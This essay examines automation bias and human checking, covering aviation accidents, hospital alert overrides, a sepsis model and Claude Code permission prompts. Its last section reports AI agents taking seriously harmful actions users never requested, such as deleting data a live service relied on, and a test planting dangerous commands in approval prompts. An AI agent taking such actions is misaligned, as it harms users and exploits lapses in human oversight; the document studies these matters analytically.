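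*AI Consilium* cites research finding that clinicians with language models do better on average than those without them on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varies by model, study design and type of case. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish favourable results, may exaggerate the benefit.

A doctor can usefully check an AI that is more accurate than she is if she has evidence it has not seen. If she overrules it on her own judgment alone, she will, on average, make things worse. But a new blood test can correct the AI, just as a pressure gauge that does not depend on a leak detector can correct the detector. These comparisons use written cases, which contain all the information that exists about the patient. They therefore leave out the kind of check that would be most useful, and can make human checking look pointless.

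### How trials differ from ordinary work

Wrong advice was about 13 times as common in the main part of the mammogram study (30% of suggestions) as in the lung trial (2.3%). At the 30% rate, wrong suggestions lowered overall accuracy by about 18 percentage points for inexperienced readers and 11 for very experienced ones. If the readers had reacted to each wrong suggestion in the same way but only 2.3% of suggestions had been wrong, the drops would have been about 1.4 and 0.8 points.

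However, people would probably react differently if mistakes were rarer. The students in Manzey's chemical plant experiment mostly stopped checking alarms when 90% of them were true, and doctors who rarely see a mistake may likewise be more inclined to accept the next one. Experiments with frequent mistakes can overestimate the total harm while underestimating how often people follow a given mistake.

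Participants also know that researchers are watching them, which may make them more careful than they would be on an ordinary shift. But they may be less careful because no passenger or patient can be harmed. Pilots also have more reason to believe a fire message in a simulator, where sessions often include emergencies, than on a quiet flight, where the message would probably be false.

Evidence from patient care avoids some of these problems. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10% of these cases overall, patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent blood clots. The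 clinicians did much better than the pilots with the false engine fire, but doctors usually have more time to check.

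## Accident investigations and the lessons of airline crews

For about half a century, airlines have worried about junior pilots who see a danger but don't press their concerns. Their main remedy, first prompted by accidents, is crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to communicate, monitor each other and challenge mistakes. If supervisors can defer to a machine much as first officers defer to a captain, similar training might help them.

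### Two take-offs

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people in the deadliest aviation accident. A KLM captain had begun his take-off while a Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. He had already opened the throttles once and stopped when his first officer pointed out that they had no clearance. The controller then gave the crew a route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. The captain started to roll while the first officer was still reading the route back, and this time the first officer did not tell him to stop. Seconds later the flight engineer, who had heard the Pan Am crew on the radio, asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain answered emphatically that it was, and the engineer didn't ask again.

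The first officer may have stayed silent out of deference to the captain, who ran KLM's 747 training and had recently examined him for his qualification on the aircraft. He may instead have thought that they now had permission, and overlapping radio calls had partly drowned out the controller's instruction to wait. The recording doesn't show what the crew believed, so the reason for his silence remains uncertain.

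In the second accident, the junior pilot did object. On 13 January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 left Washington National Airport in snow, struck a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people. Ice had blocked the sensors for the main thrust gauges, so they showed take-off power when the engines were producing much less. The first officer was flying. As the aircraft gathered speed, he said that something didn't seem right, then that it wasn't right. The captain replied that it was, and read out the airspeed. The first officer disagreed again but immediately added that maybe it was right, and a little later said he didn't know.

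The first officer's challenge weakened, although the instruments had not become more reassuring and he had learned only that the captain disagreed. Some of that shift may have been reasonable, since an experienced captain's disagreement is evidence too. But if the captain was relying on the blocked gauges, his confidence was not additional evidence, while the other engine instruments and the slow acceleration were independent signs of trouble. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, listed causes that included the captain's failure to abandon the take-off after the first officer had drawn his attention to the readings.

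### Silence in the accident record

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) looks for such failures in 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990, including Air Florida's. These were all the accidents of large US airlines in that period that the Board had investigated in depth and attributed at least partly to the crew. The review identifies 302 errors, including 70 failures by one crew member to monitor or challenge another's mistake. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the accidents. In 19 accidents, such a failure followed the last error that the Board counted as a cause, often at the crew's final chance to avoid the crash.

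Crew members let some kinds of mistake pass much more often than others. The Board's counts give these shares for the four most common kinds:

| Kind of mistake | Number | Recorded as unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the situation, such as descending too early | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Bad decision, such as continuing an unstable approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Poor handling of the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
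| Slip in procedure, such as a missed callout | 73 | 11 | 15% |

The shares are minimums, because the Board could not always document whether someone had objected, and it counted each silence against only one mistake even when several happened together. A first officer may also have agreed with a decision that only looks bad in hindsight, whereas what a checklist requires is not in dispute.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the US aviation regulator about the study, suggests that a first officer may stay silent because he worries that questioning a captain's decision will look like questioning the captain's authority. He also has to choose when to speak. Of the 28 unchallenged decisions, 20 were failures to act, and a captain who fails to break off an approach gives no signal of when to object. The first officer can always wait a few more seconds in the hope that the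 captain will correct the problem himself.

The Board could not tell whether a silent crew member had missed the mistake or had noticed it and kept quiet. Deference to rank directly explains only the second case. In pilots' own reports of less serious incidents, the monitoring pilot had often been too busy with paperwork or with programming the flight computer to catch the error, so more courage to speak up would not have helped.

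The count also depends on what the Board accepted as a challenge. In one accident, almost certainly the 1978 crash of a United Airlines flight at Portland, Oregon, the crew circled until the fuel ran out. The Board recorded that the first officer and the flight engineer had failed to express timely concern. Psych Safety's *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, a summary of a 1998 paper on rank, describes the engineer repeatedly voicing concern while the captain's attention was elsewhere. A warning that is late or too hedged to be effective can count as silence in one account and as an ignored warning in another.

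The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. Captains often take the controls in bad weather or while the aircraft is taxiing, so the NTSB set aside the 22 accidents in which such circumstances could explain the imbalance. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If each pilot had been equally likely to be flying, the captain would have been flying in 13 or more of the 15 by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Still, the NTSB declined to draw a conclusion from the imbalance.

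One reading is that accidents are more likely when the junior pilot has to catch the senior pilot's mistakes. Another is that captains make worse decisions when they are busy flying, and the Board cites a simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were at the controls. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that a later review of research on who flies and who monitors attributed the effect to a mix of workload, expertise and status. The review also notes a 2010 study in which captains and first officers were equally unlikely to challenge errors, which would be surprising if rank were the main obstacle.

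Unfamiliarity may also have contributed, since a first officer who has just met the captain has little idea how the captain will take a correction. In 7 of the 16 accidents with the relevant records (44%), the captain and first officer were on their first flight together, compared with between 3% and 11% of flights at four airlines that the Board sampled in 1993.

### Experiments on rank

Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues tested in 1998 whether rank alone changes how competent a pilot seems. According to Psych Safety, they gave student aviators identical biographies of two colleagues, one labelled a pilot and the other a copilot. The students rated the pilot higher on every measure, including teaching ability, which has little to do with rank in a cockpit. They had treated the title as a sign of a person's general worth. They judged people only on paper, so the experiment can't show how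 much rank would sway them in flight.

In *Hierarchy in the cockpit*, Fabre and colleagues (2022) had 17 student pilots who had almost finished their training make a series of landing decisions. The students first decided alone whether to land or to "go around" (break off the approach and climb away), then decided again as first officers to a captain. According to *How does the cockpit pecking order impact decision-making during the final approach*, an account by one of the researchers in The Conversation, the team built up the captain's authority by using a real Air France A380 captain, in uniform, who greeted each student with a firm handshake and told an invented story about landing safely in bad conditions. He chose to land in every situation except the most dangerous ones.

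Students on their own landed in 57% of the moderately risky situations, 34% of the highly risky ones and 30% of the extremely risky ones. With the captain, the likelihood of landing rose by 19% in moderately risky situations and by 15% in highly risky ones. If these are percentage points, the rates rose to about 76% and 49%.

To separate two effects, the researchers asked students for a private decision before revealing the captain's choice, then for a final decision afterwards. In moderately risky situations, students were already more willing to land before they learned his choice, which the researchers attribute to a wish to impress him. In highly risky situations, they became more willing only after learning that he wanted to land. The captain's story may explain some of the first effect, since students could take it as expert testimony that such landings are manageable. Every student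 made the solo decisions first, so practice could also have contributed.

The captain's influence could also make students more cautious. In extremely risky situations he called for a go-around, and students chose to land only 8% of the time, compared with 30% when they were alone. Removing his authority would therefore have prevented some bad landings but allowed others.

Students who saw the captain as more authoritative shifted more towards his decision. Psych Safety's *Hierarchy in the Cockpit* concludes that trust explained none of the shift, because the correlation between the shift and how trustworthy students thought him was only 0.109. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 17, since the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6 and trust might matter quite a lot. The experiment supports the idea that people can defer to someone for reasons other than believing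 him right, but it is weak evidence about how the two motives compare. All the students were men, and the gap in status between a trainee and an A380 captain is wider than the one most working first officers face.

### Teaching people to challenge

After Portland, Tenerife and similar accidents, NASA and the airlines held a workshop in 1979 on how crews use the people and information available to them, and crew resource management (CRM) developed during the 1980s. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes early courses that borrowed material from business schools and assessed pilots' personalities and leadership styles. Pilots disliked this approach, and it did not necessarily change what they did. Over two decades, airlines moved towards teaching specific behaviours that crews could practise in a simulator and instructors could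 observe.

One such behaviour is to announce an action before taking it. A pilot who is about to change the autopilot's setting states the new one, the other pilot confirms that they both intend it, and both then watch the result. This gives the monitoring pilot a definite moment to object, which was missing when pilots failed to act in the NTSB's study. Crews also learn to expect errors from everyone, so pointing one out carries less stigma.

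CRM also teaches crew members to challenge a captain in steps. In one common version, PACE (probe, alert, challenge, emergency), a crew member first asks a question, then states the danger, then tells the captain what to do, and finally takes over if the captain still does nothing. Each step is harder to misunderstand than the last. Air Florida's first officer might have asked what the other engine gauges should read at take-off power, stated that they were far too low, and then told the captain to abandon the take-off. On the recording, he instead became less definite as the aircraft went faster.

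Milanovich and colleagues say assertiveness training for junior pilots can backfire. A captain may take a blunt challenge as a breach of the relationship and miss the information in it. In one case they cite, it increased hostility. The NTSB therefore wanted captains to practise receiving challenges as well as giving them. It also proposed that the flying pilot sometimes make a deliberate mistake in the simulator, because the monitoring pilot can't practise catching errors if the flying pilot makes none.

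It is hard to establish how much CRM has improved safety. Passenger deaths per million boardings on US airlines fell from 0.42 in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88. But according to Shively and colleagues, major airlines did not introduce their training programmes until the 1990s, and engines and navigation had also improved between the two periods. The NTSB's study couldn't test the training either, because crew members' records of earlier CRM classes were nearly all the same. The Board recommended compulsory training because it had found the kind of errors that CRM is meant to prevent.

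There is better evidence that the training changes behaviour. Trained crews generally coordinate and communicate better when researchers observe them in simulators, but this doesn't show whether they crash less often. Crews also need refresher training. The NTSB quotes the US regulator's guidance that attitudes tend to return to their former level without it. In a 1993 survey, three of eight large airlines gave newly promoted first officers no practice with a full crew in a simulator.

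Captains still ignore challenges from first officers. In 2011, the first officer of First Air flight 6560 noticed the aircraft drifting off course as it approached Resolute Bay in the Canadian Arctic. He repeatedly warned the captain, who continued the approach, and the aircraft hit a hill. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* (2018) attributes the captain's response to the halo effect, in which people judge someone by unrelated characteristics or past events. Whatever the captain's reason, a first officer who speaks up needs either a captain who will listen or the confidence to take over.

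### Can a machine be the captain?

Shively and colleagues propose extending CRM to automation, with the pilot still the leader and the machine in the junior role. They point out that fear won't stop a machine from giving a warning, and ask how designers can make sure that the human listens. One accident in the NTSB's study illustrates this problem. An alarm sounded because the aircraft was too close to the ground, but neither pilot checked the altitude against the radar altimeter, the captain did not climb away, and the flight engineer switched the alarm off.

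A supervisor who trusts a leak detector too much has the opposite problem, because she is in the first officer's position. According to The Conversation, first officers find it hard to challenge captains mainly because they see captains as more experienced, don't want to damage the relationship, and fear retaliation.

The first reason applies fully to a machine. People can believe that a detector is more accurate than their own judgment, and if they react to machines as Milanovich's students reacted to titles, they may extend that belief too far. A supervisor who knows that a detector measures ammonia accurately might assume that it would also detect a failure in its own sensor. Nobody has shown that cockpit rank and a machine's reputation affect people alike in this way, but the idea can be tested.

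The second reason doesn't apply, since a detector can't take offence. It can't be impressed either, so a supervisor alone with it at night should feel less of the wish to look competent that seemed to motivate Fabre's students.

Any punishment for the supervisor would come from her employer, or from a court if she dismisses a true warning and someone is hurt. This can be worse than facing a captain in one respect, because a captain may forget that his first officer contradicted him, but a log contains every warning she has dismissed, with the time and her name. Assertiveness training would teach her to speak up but would not remove that record.

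Rank between people also mostly affects what they say. A first officer can glance at a gauge without anyone minding, but he takes a risk when he tells the captain what it shows. The warehouse supervisor can read the gauge just as privately, and dismissing the warning is the equivalent of speaking up. The analogy therefore fits people who look at contrary evidence and follow the system anyway better than it fits people who never look. It could still apply to the second group if they don't look because they know they won't dare to act on what they find.

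A captain can also answer a challenge with reasons, or change his mind. Shively and colleagues list three abilities that good crew decision-making requires and that automation typically lacked when they wrote: evaluating an option the human suggests, explaining its own suggestion, and comparing the two. A pressure alarm still lacks all three. A modern chatbot can respond when asked to do any of them, but its response may rest on the same faulty information as its first answer. Asking it whether it is sure could then be as little help as asking Air Florida's captain, who was looking at the blocked gauges.

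The early steps of a graded challenge, such as repeating a question more firmly, lose much of their value with a machine. They may get a captain's attention, but they won't change a detector's output. The supervisor would do better to go straight to evidence that does not depend on the detector. A colleague helps only if he has such evidence, and the pairs in Skitka's flight task had none.

Shively and colleagues suggest settling such matters beforehand with "working agreements", which specify when the human acts and when the machine does. In their example, the automation follows a route by itself but asks the operator to verify when it detects a possible hazard. A warehouse could similarly let the detector stop the compressors by itself when two separate sensors agree, and require a gauge reading otherwise. Shively and colleagues argue from the success of human crews and include no experiment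 on whether crew resource management with a machine makes anyone safer. The NTSB's accidents don't provide that evidence either, since none involved the most automated cockpits of the time.

### A correct warning that a crew overruled

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner of Bashkirian Airlines and a DHL cargo jet were flying towards each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and coordinates its instructions so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A Swiss controller working alone noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds afterwards, TCAS instructed them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people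 on board.

The Tupolev's crew had noticed the warning. One of the pilots pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They followed the controller's instruction, which was wrong. This counts against the view that automation bias is the normal human failing.

The Tupolev crew gave the controller the authority their training had given him, and it would be unfair to call this mere prejudice in favour of people. The aircraft's operating manual ranked the controller's instructions second only to looking out of the window as a means of avoiding a collision, and treated TCAS as an additional aid. International rules at the time did not clearly settle which instruction crews should follow.

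In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must immediately follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the instruction. Once a crew reports that it is following TCAS, the controller must stop directing the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

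The rule to obey TCAS suits a danger that may strike before anyone can finish checking, and the checking rule also favours acting at once in that case. Obeying TCAS is also valuable partly because the other crew obeys it, whereas the leak detector doesn't require this coordination. Climbing is safe only because the other crew is descending, and neither crew can see what the other has decided. If each crew judged for itself whether to trust TCAS, a choice that looked sensible in one cockpit could turn a correct manoeuvre in the other into a collision.

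That makes TCAS a poor model for warnings in general. A needless climb does little harm, while a needless engine shutdown or evacuation may do a great deal. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message also had other indicators they could have checked, and nobody else's safety depended on their acting within seconds.

### A wrong classification that crews accepted

Nine months after Überlingen, in the first weeks of the Iraq war, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 they shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, and on 2 April they shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

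The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the aircraft had not responded to the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment was faulty. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but had received little training in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

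Waiting would therefore have saved the airmen, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if a real missile had been coming. The case for acting at once depends on how likely a real missile was, and real missiles were far rarer than friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while the Iraqi air force stayed on the ground. Even if the system had misclassified only one friendly sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false missile warnings. A crew that knew only how well Patriot recognised real missiles could have trusted each warning far too much.

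Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use Patriot to argue that organisations can build automation bias into their procedures. They describe the Army's use of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's use of its AEGIS ship-defence system as biased towards the human. They also treat AEGIS as a case in which bias against the automation did harm. Organisations with similar technology can therefore divide authority between people and machines quite differently, depending on doctrine and training.

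The same explanation fits Überlingen, although the crews there and in Iraq made opposite mistakes. The Tupolev's manual put the controller first, the Patriot crews' training put the software first, and in each case people under severe time pressure followed the source their organisation had told them to trust. This suggests that institutional backing may matter more than whether an advisor is human. However, two accidents chosen for their contrast can't show how often either mistake happens, and poor information contributed to both. The Tupolev's crew could not see the instruction TCAS had given the DHL jet, and the Patriot crew could not identify the Tornado by other means in the time they had.

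### What disasters leave out

Accident investigations overrepresent failures to challenge a mistake, because crews who challenge one successfully usually land safely. Suppose crews make 1,000 serious mistakes and someone challenges 900 of them. If 90% of the challenges lead to a correction, 90 challenged mistakes remain uncorrected, along with the 100 that nobody challenged. If each remaining mistake is equally likely to cause a crash, 53% of crashes will follow a mistake that nobody challenged, even though crews stayed silent about only 10% of their mistakes. The NTSB's finding of failures in 31 of 37 accidents is therefore compatible with crews usually speaking up.

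The same problem affects any estimate of how far people defer to machines, because cases that end safely are rarely investigated. If an operator rejects a false missile classification, there is no accident to investigate. A pilot who obeys a needless TCAS instruction may only have to explain an altitude deviation of a few hundred feet. The Board acknowledged that it had studied only flights that ended in accidents, so it could not compare successful crews with unsuccessful ones. It also noted that lapses of attention or reasoning rarely leave a trace in wreckage.

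Investigators can also learn from near misses. In January 2001, about 18 months before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend when TCAS had instructed the crew to climb. Japan asked for clearer international rules, but they came only after the deaths at Überlingen. Regulators who took the near miss as seriously as a crash would have had most of the information they needed to clarify the rules earlier.

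## Usage records: repeated warnings in hospitals and from AI agents

Accident reports leave out uneventful days and rarely cover warnings that people handled well, but the software that gives warnings usually records them whatever the outcome. Hospital prescribing systems log each alert and what the doctor ordered next, and AI agents (systems that carry out actions on a computer) can log each request for permission and the user's answer. These logs show what people did after a message appeared, but almost nothing about what they looked at before responding.

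### Drug alerts

A prescribing system compares each new order with the patient's record and alerts the doctor if, for example, the dose looks too high or the patient is allergic to a similar drug. A doctor who keeps the order anyway has overridden the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overrides. Depending on the study, doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and clinicians who later examined the cases judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

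The second range is so wide partly because each research team wrote its own criteria. In two studies of intensive care units that both began in 2016, reviewers looked at overridden alerts about drug interactions. One team judged none of the overrides appropriate, and the other judged 82% appropriate. The two systems may have warned of different interactions, but the doctors probably didn't differ that much. Reviewers within each study usually agreed, but this shows only that they applied their own study's criteria consistently.

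All five studies in the review that looked at the consequences of inappropriate overrides reported more adverse drug effects. But *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found only one study of what happened to patients after doctors overrode allergy alerts, and in that study harm was infrequent.

One of the larger sets of records comes from the emergency department of a teaching hospital in Seoul. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, analysed 18 months of orders by 611 doctors. The system gave 102,887 alerts, about 14 for every 100 orders, and doctors overrode 63.8% of them. Residents, who are still in training, overrode 64.2%, fellows 61.1% and faculty members 55.9%. Many people expect experienced doctors to override more often, because they already know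 most of what the alerts tell them.

### Why an override is not a missed check

Alerts in the Seoul system appear as a line of text in the order form, and the doctor doesn't have to respond. Yoo and colleagues therefore inferred overrides from the orders, counting one whenever a dose alert appeared and the doctor didn't change the dose. That count includes both doctors who had confirmed the dose in the patient's chart and doctors who never noticed the alert.

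Some systems stop doctors and ask why they are overriding a warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) studied one at a university hospital in Alabama, where doctors and other prescribers received 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023 and overrode 98.9% of them. The recorded reason for 29.1% of overrides, about 29,000, was "Chart Review: No action", but this may not mean that anyone checked the patient's chart each time. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often see a false alert coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

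The override rates are better evidence of whether prescribers checked the patient's history. Those who did should be more willing to override an alert if the patient had already received the drug. But prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts for patients who had received it before and 98.8% for patients with no record of having done so. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. These similar rates suggest that few prescribers checked the history, but the rates would also be similar if nearly all the alerts were false regardless of history. About 90% of the alerts concerned a drug that was only related to the one on the patient's allergy list.

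In Seoul, the override rate varied much more. Doctors overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most severely ill patients, 68.6% for the least ill, and 86.4% for patients who came in with a cut. They seem to have taken the patient's condition into account, or they may have prescribed different drugs for different conditions.

Reviewing charts can show whether a doctor was right to override an alert, but not whether anyone checked the alert first. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) examined 382 alerts from the same emergency department in Seoul, focusing on 20 kinds that doctors often overrode. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse used the patient's record to judge whether each alert was relevant and whether the doctor who received it had responded appropriately.

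| Reviewers' judgment of the alert | Doctor followed it | Doctor overrode it | Reviewers could not judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant (28 alerts) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant (354 alerts) | 8 | 340 | 6 |

The doctors responded appropriately to 353 of the 382 alerts, or 92.4%. A doctor who ignored every alert without reading it would have scored slightly higher, at 92.7%, because 354 of the alerts were irrelevant. When so few alerts matter, doctors who check carefully and doctors who dismiss alerts by reflex get nearly the same score. The same problem affects every high rate of "appropriate" overrides in the review by Poly and colleagues.

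The doctors followed 46% of the relevant alerts and only 2% of the irrelevant ones, so they were probably not ignoring everything. The difference is some of the best evidence in the hospital records that doctors tell good alerts from bad. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the reviewers' definition of a relevant alert included having helped the doctor, so a doctor's decision to follow an alert may have made the reviewers more likely to call it relevant. The three reviewers also agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant, and less on the doctors' responses.

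Park and colleagues also found that the logs can misrepresent what a doctor did. They deliberately chose 182 alerts logged as followed and 200 logged as overridden, then read the charts and counted 355 overrides in total. At least 155 of the 182 "followed" alerts must therefore have been overridden. Often the doctor had removed the order when the alert appeared, then placed it again within 48 hours. A log that counts only the first response can greatly exaggerate how often people comply, though the gap would probably be smaller for alerts that doctors override less often.

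### Too many alerts, or the same one again

The usual explanation for high override rates in hospitals is alert fatigue, a term that covers at least two things. One is overload, in which a doctor has too much work, or work that is too complicated, to pick out the informative alerts. The other is desensitisation, in which a doctor responds less and less to a particular alert because she has seen it so many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) set out to test the two separately in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using records of drug alerts and of reminders about recommended care.

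Overload and desensitisation should affect behaviour differently. Suppose the warehouse supervisor stops checking the ammonia gauge when she gets a warning. If she is overloaded, she should start checking again on a quiet night, and she should neglect new kinds of warning as much as old ones. If she is desensitised, she will ignore the ammonia warning even when she has nothing else to do, but she might take a new smoke warning seriously. Reducing her workload would help if she is overloaded but do little if she is desensitised.

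Park and colleagues cite earlier findings that doctors became less likely to accept alerts as the number of alerts rose, especially when the same alerts were repeated. This fits both explanations, since a doctor who gets many alerts usually sees many repeats. But ignoring repeats may also be sensible, because a doctor who checked an alert the first time has little reason to check it again for the same patient. The hospital in Alabama gave an average of 11 allergy alerts for each patient who had any.

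Changes over years are also hard to interpret. Légat and colleagues report that doctors at two large academic centres overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Growing fatigue could explain the rise, but so could changes in the alerts, the drugs doctors prescribed or the doctors, since few of the residents of 2004 would still have been residents in 2013.

Repetition might also explain why residents in Seoul overrode more alerts than their seniors. The 357 residents received about 261 alerts each, compared with 53 for each fellow and 17 for each faculty member, so they had more practice at dismissing them. But residents may also often enter orders that a senior doctor has already decided on, and then have little freedom to change them in response to an alert. Légat and colleagues also cite a study of two hospitals that found no significant difference by level of training,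 so the pattern may not be general.

People also dismiss alerts without being tired of them. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a qualitative study, describes a clinician who felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them. This resembles the laboratory finding that people sensibly ignore alarms that are mostly false. Others dismissed alerts that appeared at the wrong moment, such as when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose, though they may have been willing to consider them at another time.

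### An alert for sepsis

Most drug alerts follow fixed rules. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have installed, is closer to the AI advisors in the experiments. It estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from data such as laboratory results and medication. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert.

The first version performed poorly in evaluations. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. A doctor who relied on it would have responded mostly to false alerts and, by taking the absence of an alert as an all-clear, missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

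The second version of the sepsis model ranks patients by risk more accurately. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems. The chance that a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who didn't was between 82% and 92%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, the predictive value was low and the number of alerts was high.

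*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which followed three earlier outside tests of version 2, explains how a model can look good and still give mostly false alerts. The model scores each patient many times during a stay. When the researchers counted each stay once, the model had an 86% chance of ranking two patients correctly, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. When they counted each score separately, that chance fell to 62%, and about 4% of high scores were correct, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. The second count is closer to what a nurse or doctor on the ward would experience if each high score produced an alert.

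Even with a predictive value of 4%, examining the patient is worthwhile under the checking rule if missing a real case is more than 25 times as bad as the effort of the examination. An untreated case of sepsis is probably far worse than that. But the rule counts each alert as new information. If a doctor examined the patient an hour ago and the score has barely changed, another alert adds very little. She may reasonably check the first alert for each patient and skip the repeats, and then miss a later alert that is correct.

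These evaluations show that hospitals have installed a predictive system under conditions that encourage people to stop checking. They tested the model but did not record how staff responded to it, so they can't show whether staff defer to the score because a sophisticated model produced it or dismiss it as they dismiss drug alerts. To find out, a hospital would need to record whether anyone went to the bedside or opened the laboratory results after each alert.

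### When an agent asks permission

Programmers now face a similar stream of messages from AI agents. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. For a long time, it showed the user each proposed action by default and asked for approval before taking it.

A drug alert warns that something may be wrong, whereas a permission prompt only asks for review. The agent asks before many routine actions, so the prompt itself is hardly a sign of danger. Someone who approves a destructive command has followed the agent's proposal rather than dismissed a warning, much as Skitka's students followed the computer's wrong directives.

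Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier, undated Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. But a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks, and about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. The approval rate therefore leaves out many of the people who disliked the prompts most.

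Like an override rate, an approval rate doesn't show whether anyone checked. If 97% of the agent's requests were harmless and useful, a user who studied each one would approve 97% of them. Skipping the check can also be reasonable. If reading a prompt takes ten seconds and a dangerous command would destroy a full day's work, reading is worthwhile only if more than about 1 prompt in 2,900 is dangerous. For a programmer who gets 100 prompts a day, that is about one dangerous prompt a month. If the command could wipe a company's database, reading every prompt is worthwhile even if she expects a dangerous one only once in several years.

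To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

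Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, rejected it, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That is only slightly above the 3% of ordinary prompts that Claude Code's users reject in real work. These are different people, but the similarity suggests that by then the testers were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones. The article doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers themselves rejected, which would be a more direct comparison.

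The company had a reason to want a low figure, because it published the study to justify replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer as the default. It reported that the reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. This motive doesn't show that the count is wrong, but the company designed the test, and its choices could have made people look worse than they are. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, on code that wasn't theirs, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. People protecting their own projects might read more carefully, or they might read less carefully because no researcher is watching.

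The fall from 17% to 5% probably reflects habit, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. The article doesn't report whether the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, testers who clicked quickly may have got through more prompts and been careless from the start. A better design would randomly assign each tester to see the command after, say, 5 prompts or 60.

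Anthropic also looked at sessions from real work that its safety monitoring had flagged between May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data that a live service depended on, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Harmful actions do get past human approval, but these figures are weak evidence of how often. They cover only flagged sessions, an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an earlier post, the company conceded that replacing a person who carefully reviews every action with the automated reviewer would arguably be a step backwards.

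### Permission studies by independent researchers

Independent researchers have mostly asked people how they handle permission prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could pick more than one answer. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

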